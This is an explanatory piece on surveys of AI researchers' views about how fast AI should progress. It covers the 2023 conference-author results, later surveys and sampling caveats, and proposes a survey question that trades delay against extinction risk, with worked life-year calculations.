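Surveys have rarely asked AI researchers in detail about the speed of AI progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked conference authors what speed of worldwide AI progress over the following five years would leave them "most optimistic for humanity's future". The 675 respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't need to worry about rivals.

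| Preferred speed | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7% of respondents preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster progress. The 3.7-point gap could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3.3 points. A journalist could truthfully report either that most AI researchers did not want faster progress (61.6%) or that most did not want slower progress (65.3%). The clearest difference is at the extremes, where about three times as many respondents chose "much faster" as "much slower".

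"Current speed" meant the speed in October 2023. If progress has accelerated since then, a researcher who was happy with the 2023 pace might now answer "somewhat slower" without having changed their mind.

In a survey reported by Tech Brew in 2025, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% supported it. Most respondents to AAAI's survey opposed a pause in research. These results are compatible, because people can oppose both developing AI as fast as possible and stopping completely. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the option to slow down rather than a particular speed.

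In November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The gap between this result and the 34.7% from 2023 doesn't necessarily mean that opinion has shifted sharply, because the 2023 question was about all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an answer. It also asked what would make people feel optimistic, and a person might feel better about slower progress without supporting a policy to slow it.

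Surveys that ask identical questions still would not show a trend in opinion if they reached different kinds of people. For example, if 90% of safety researchers and 30% of other researchers want slower progress, a sample with 10% safety researchers would show 36% in favour and one with 40% would show 54%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

### A question about the trade-off

None of these surveys measures how much benefit researchers would give up to reduce the risk by a given amount. In the five-outcome question, the conference authors surveyed estimated how likely good and bad outcomes are, but not how much of one would make up for the other. The 54% of UCL respondents who saw more benefits than risks did not say whether they would accept a delay to reduce the risks.

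Economists often estimate such trade-offs from behaviour, such as the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes, someone with 40 years left should be willing to give up about 2.4 years' consumption to avoid a 1% risk of death. But people may feel differently about a risk to everyone than about a risk to themselves, so it would be better to ask researchers directly. A survey could use a question like this:

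> Suppose governments can set the date when developers first switch on AI that does every task better than people, and all developers will obey. Under Plan A, the date is next year. There is a 10% chance that the AI soon kills everyone. Otherwise, it adds ten healthy years to the life of everyone then alive. Plan B is the same, except that the date is ten years later and the chance is 5%. Which plan would you choose?

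Each respondent would see several pairs of plans, with the delay, the risks and the benefit varied at random. If respondents split evenly between the plans above, the typical researcher would be willing to wait about ten years for a reduction in risk of five percentage points. The survey should show the risks to half the respondents as "1 in 10" and "1 in 20", since the format may affect their choices.

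Plan B is slightly better on a simple count of life-years for people now alive. Plan A gives them a 90% chance of 50 more years, or 45 on average. Plan B gives them nearly ten years before any danger from the AI, then a 95% chance of about 40 more, or about 47 on average in total. If the AI would instead let people live for 1,400 years, Plan A would be better, with an average of about 1,260 years against 1,230, because about 8% of people would die during the wait and miss the longer lifespan. A researcher who still chose Plan B might be counting future generations, which could be checked with a follow-up question.

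The survey should also ask respondents to estimate the extinction risk. Two researchers who both say 10% might make opposite choices between the plans, which would show that they disagree about what is worth risking. If a third says 1% but chooses the same plans as one of them, those two disagree only about how likely extinction is, and new evidence about AI could lead them to agree.
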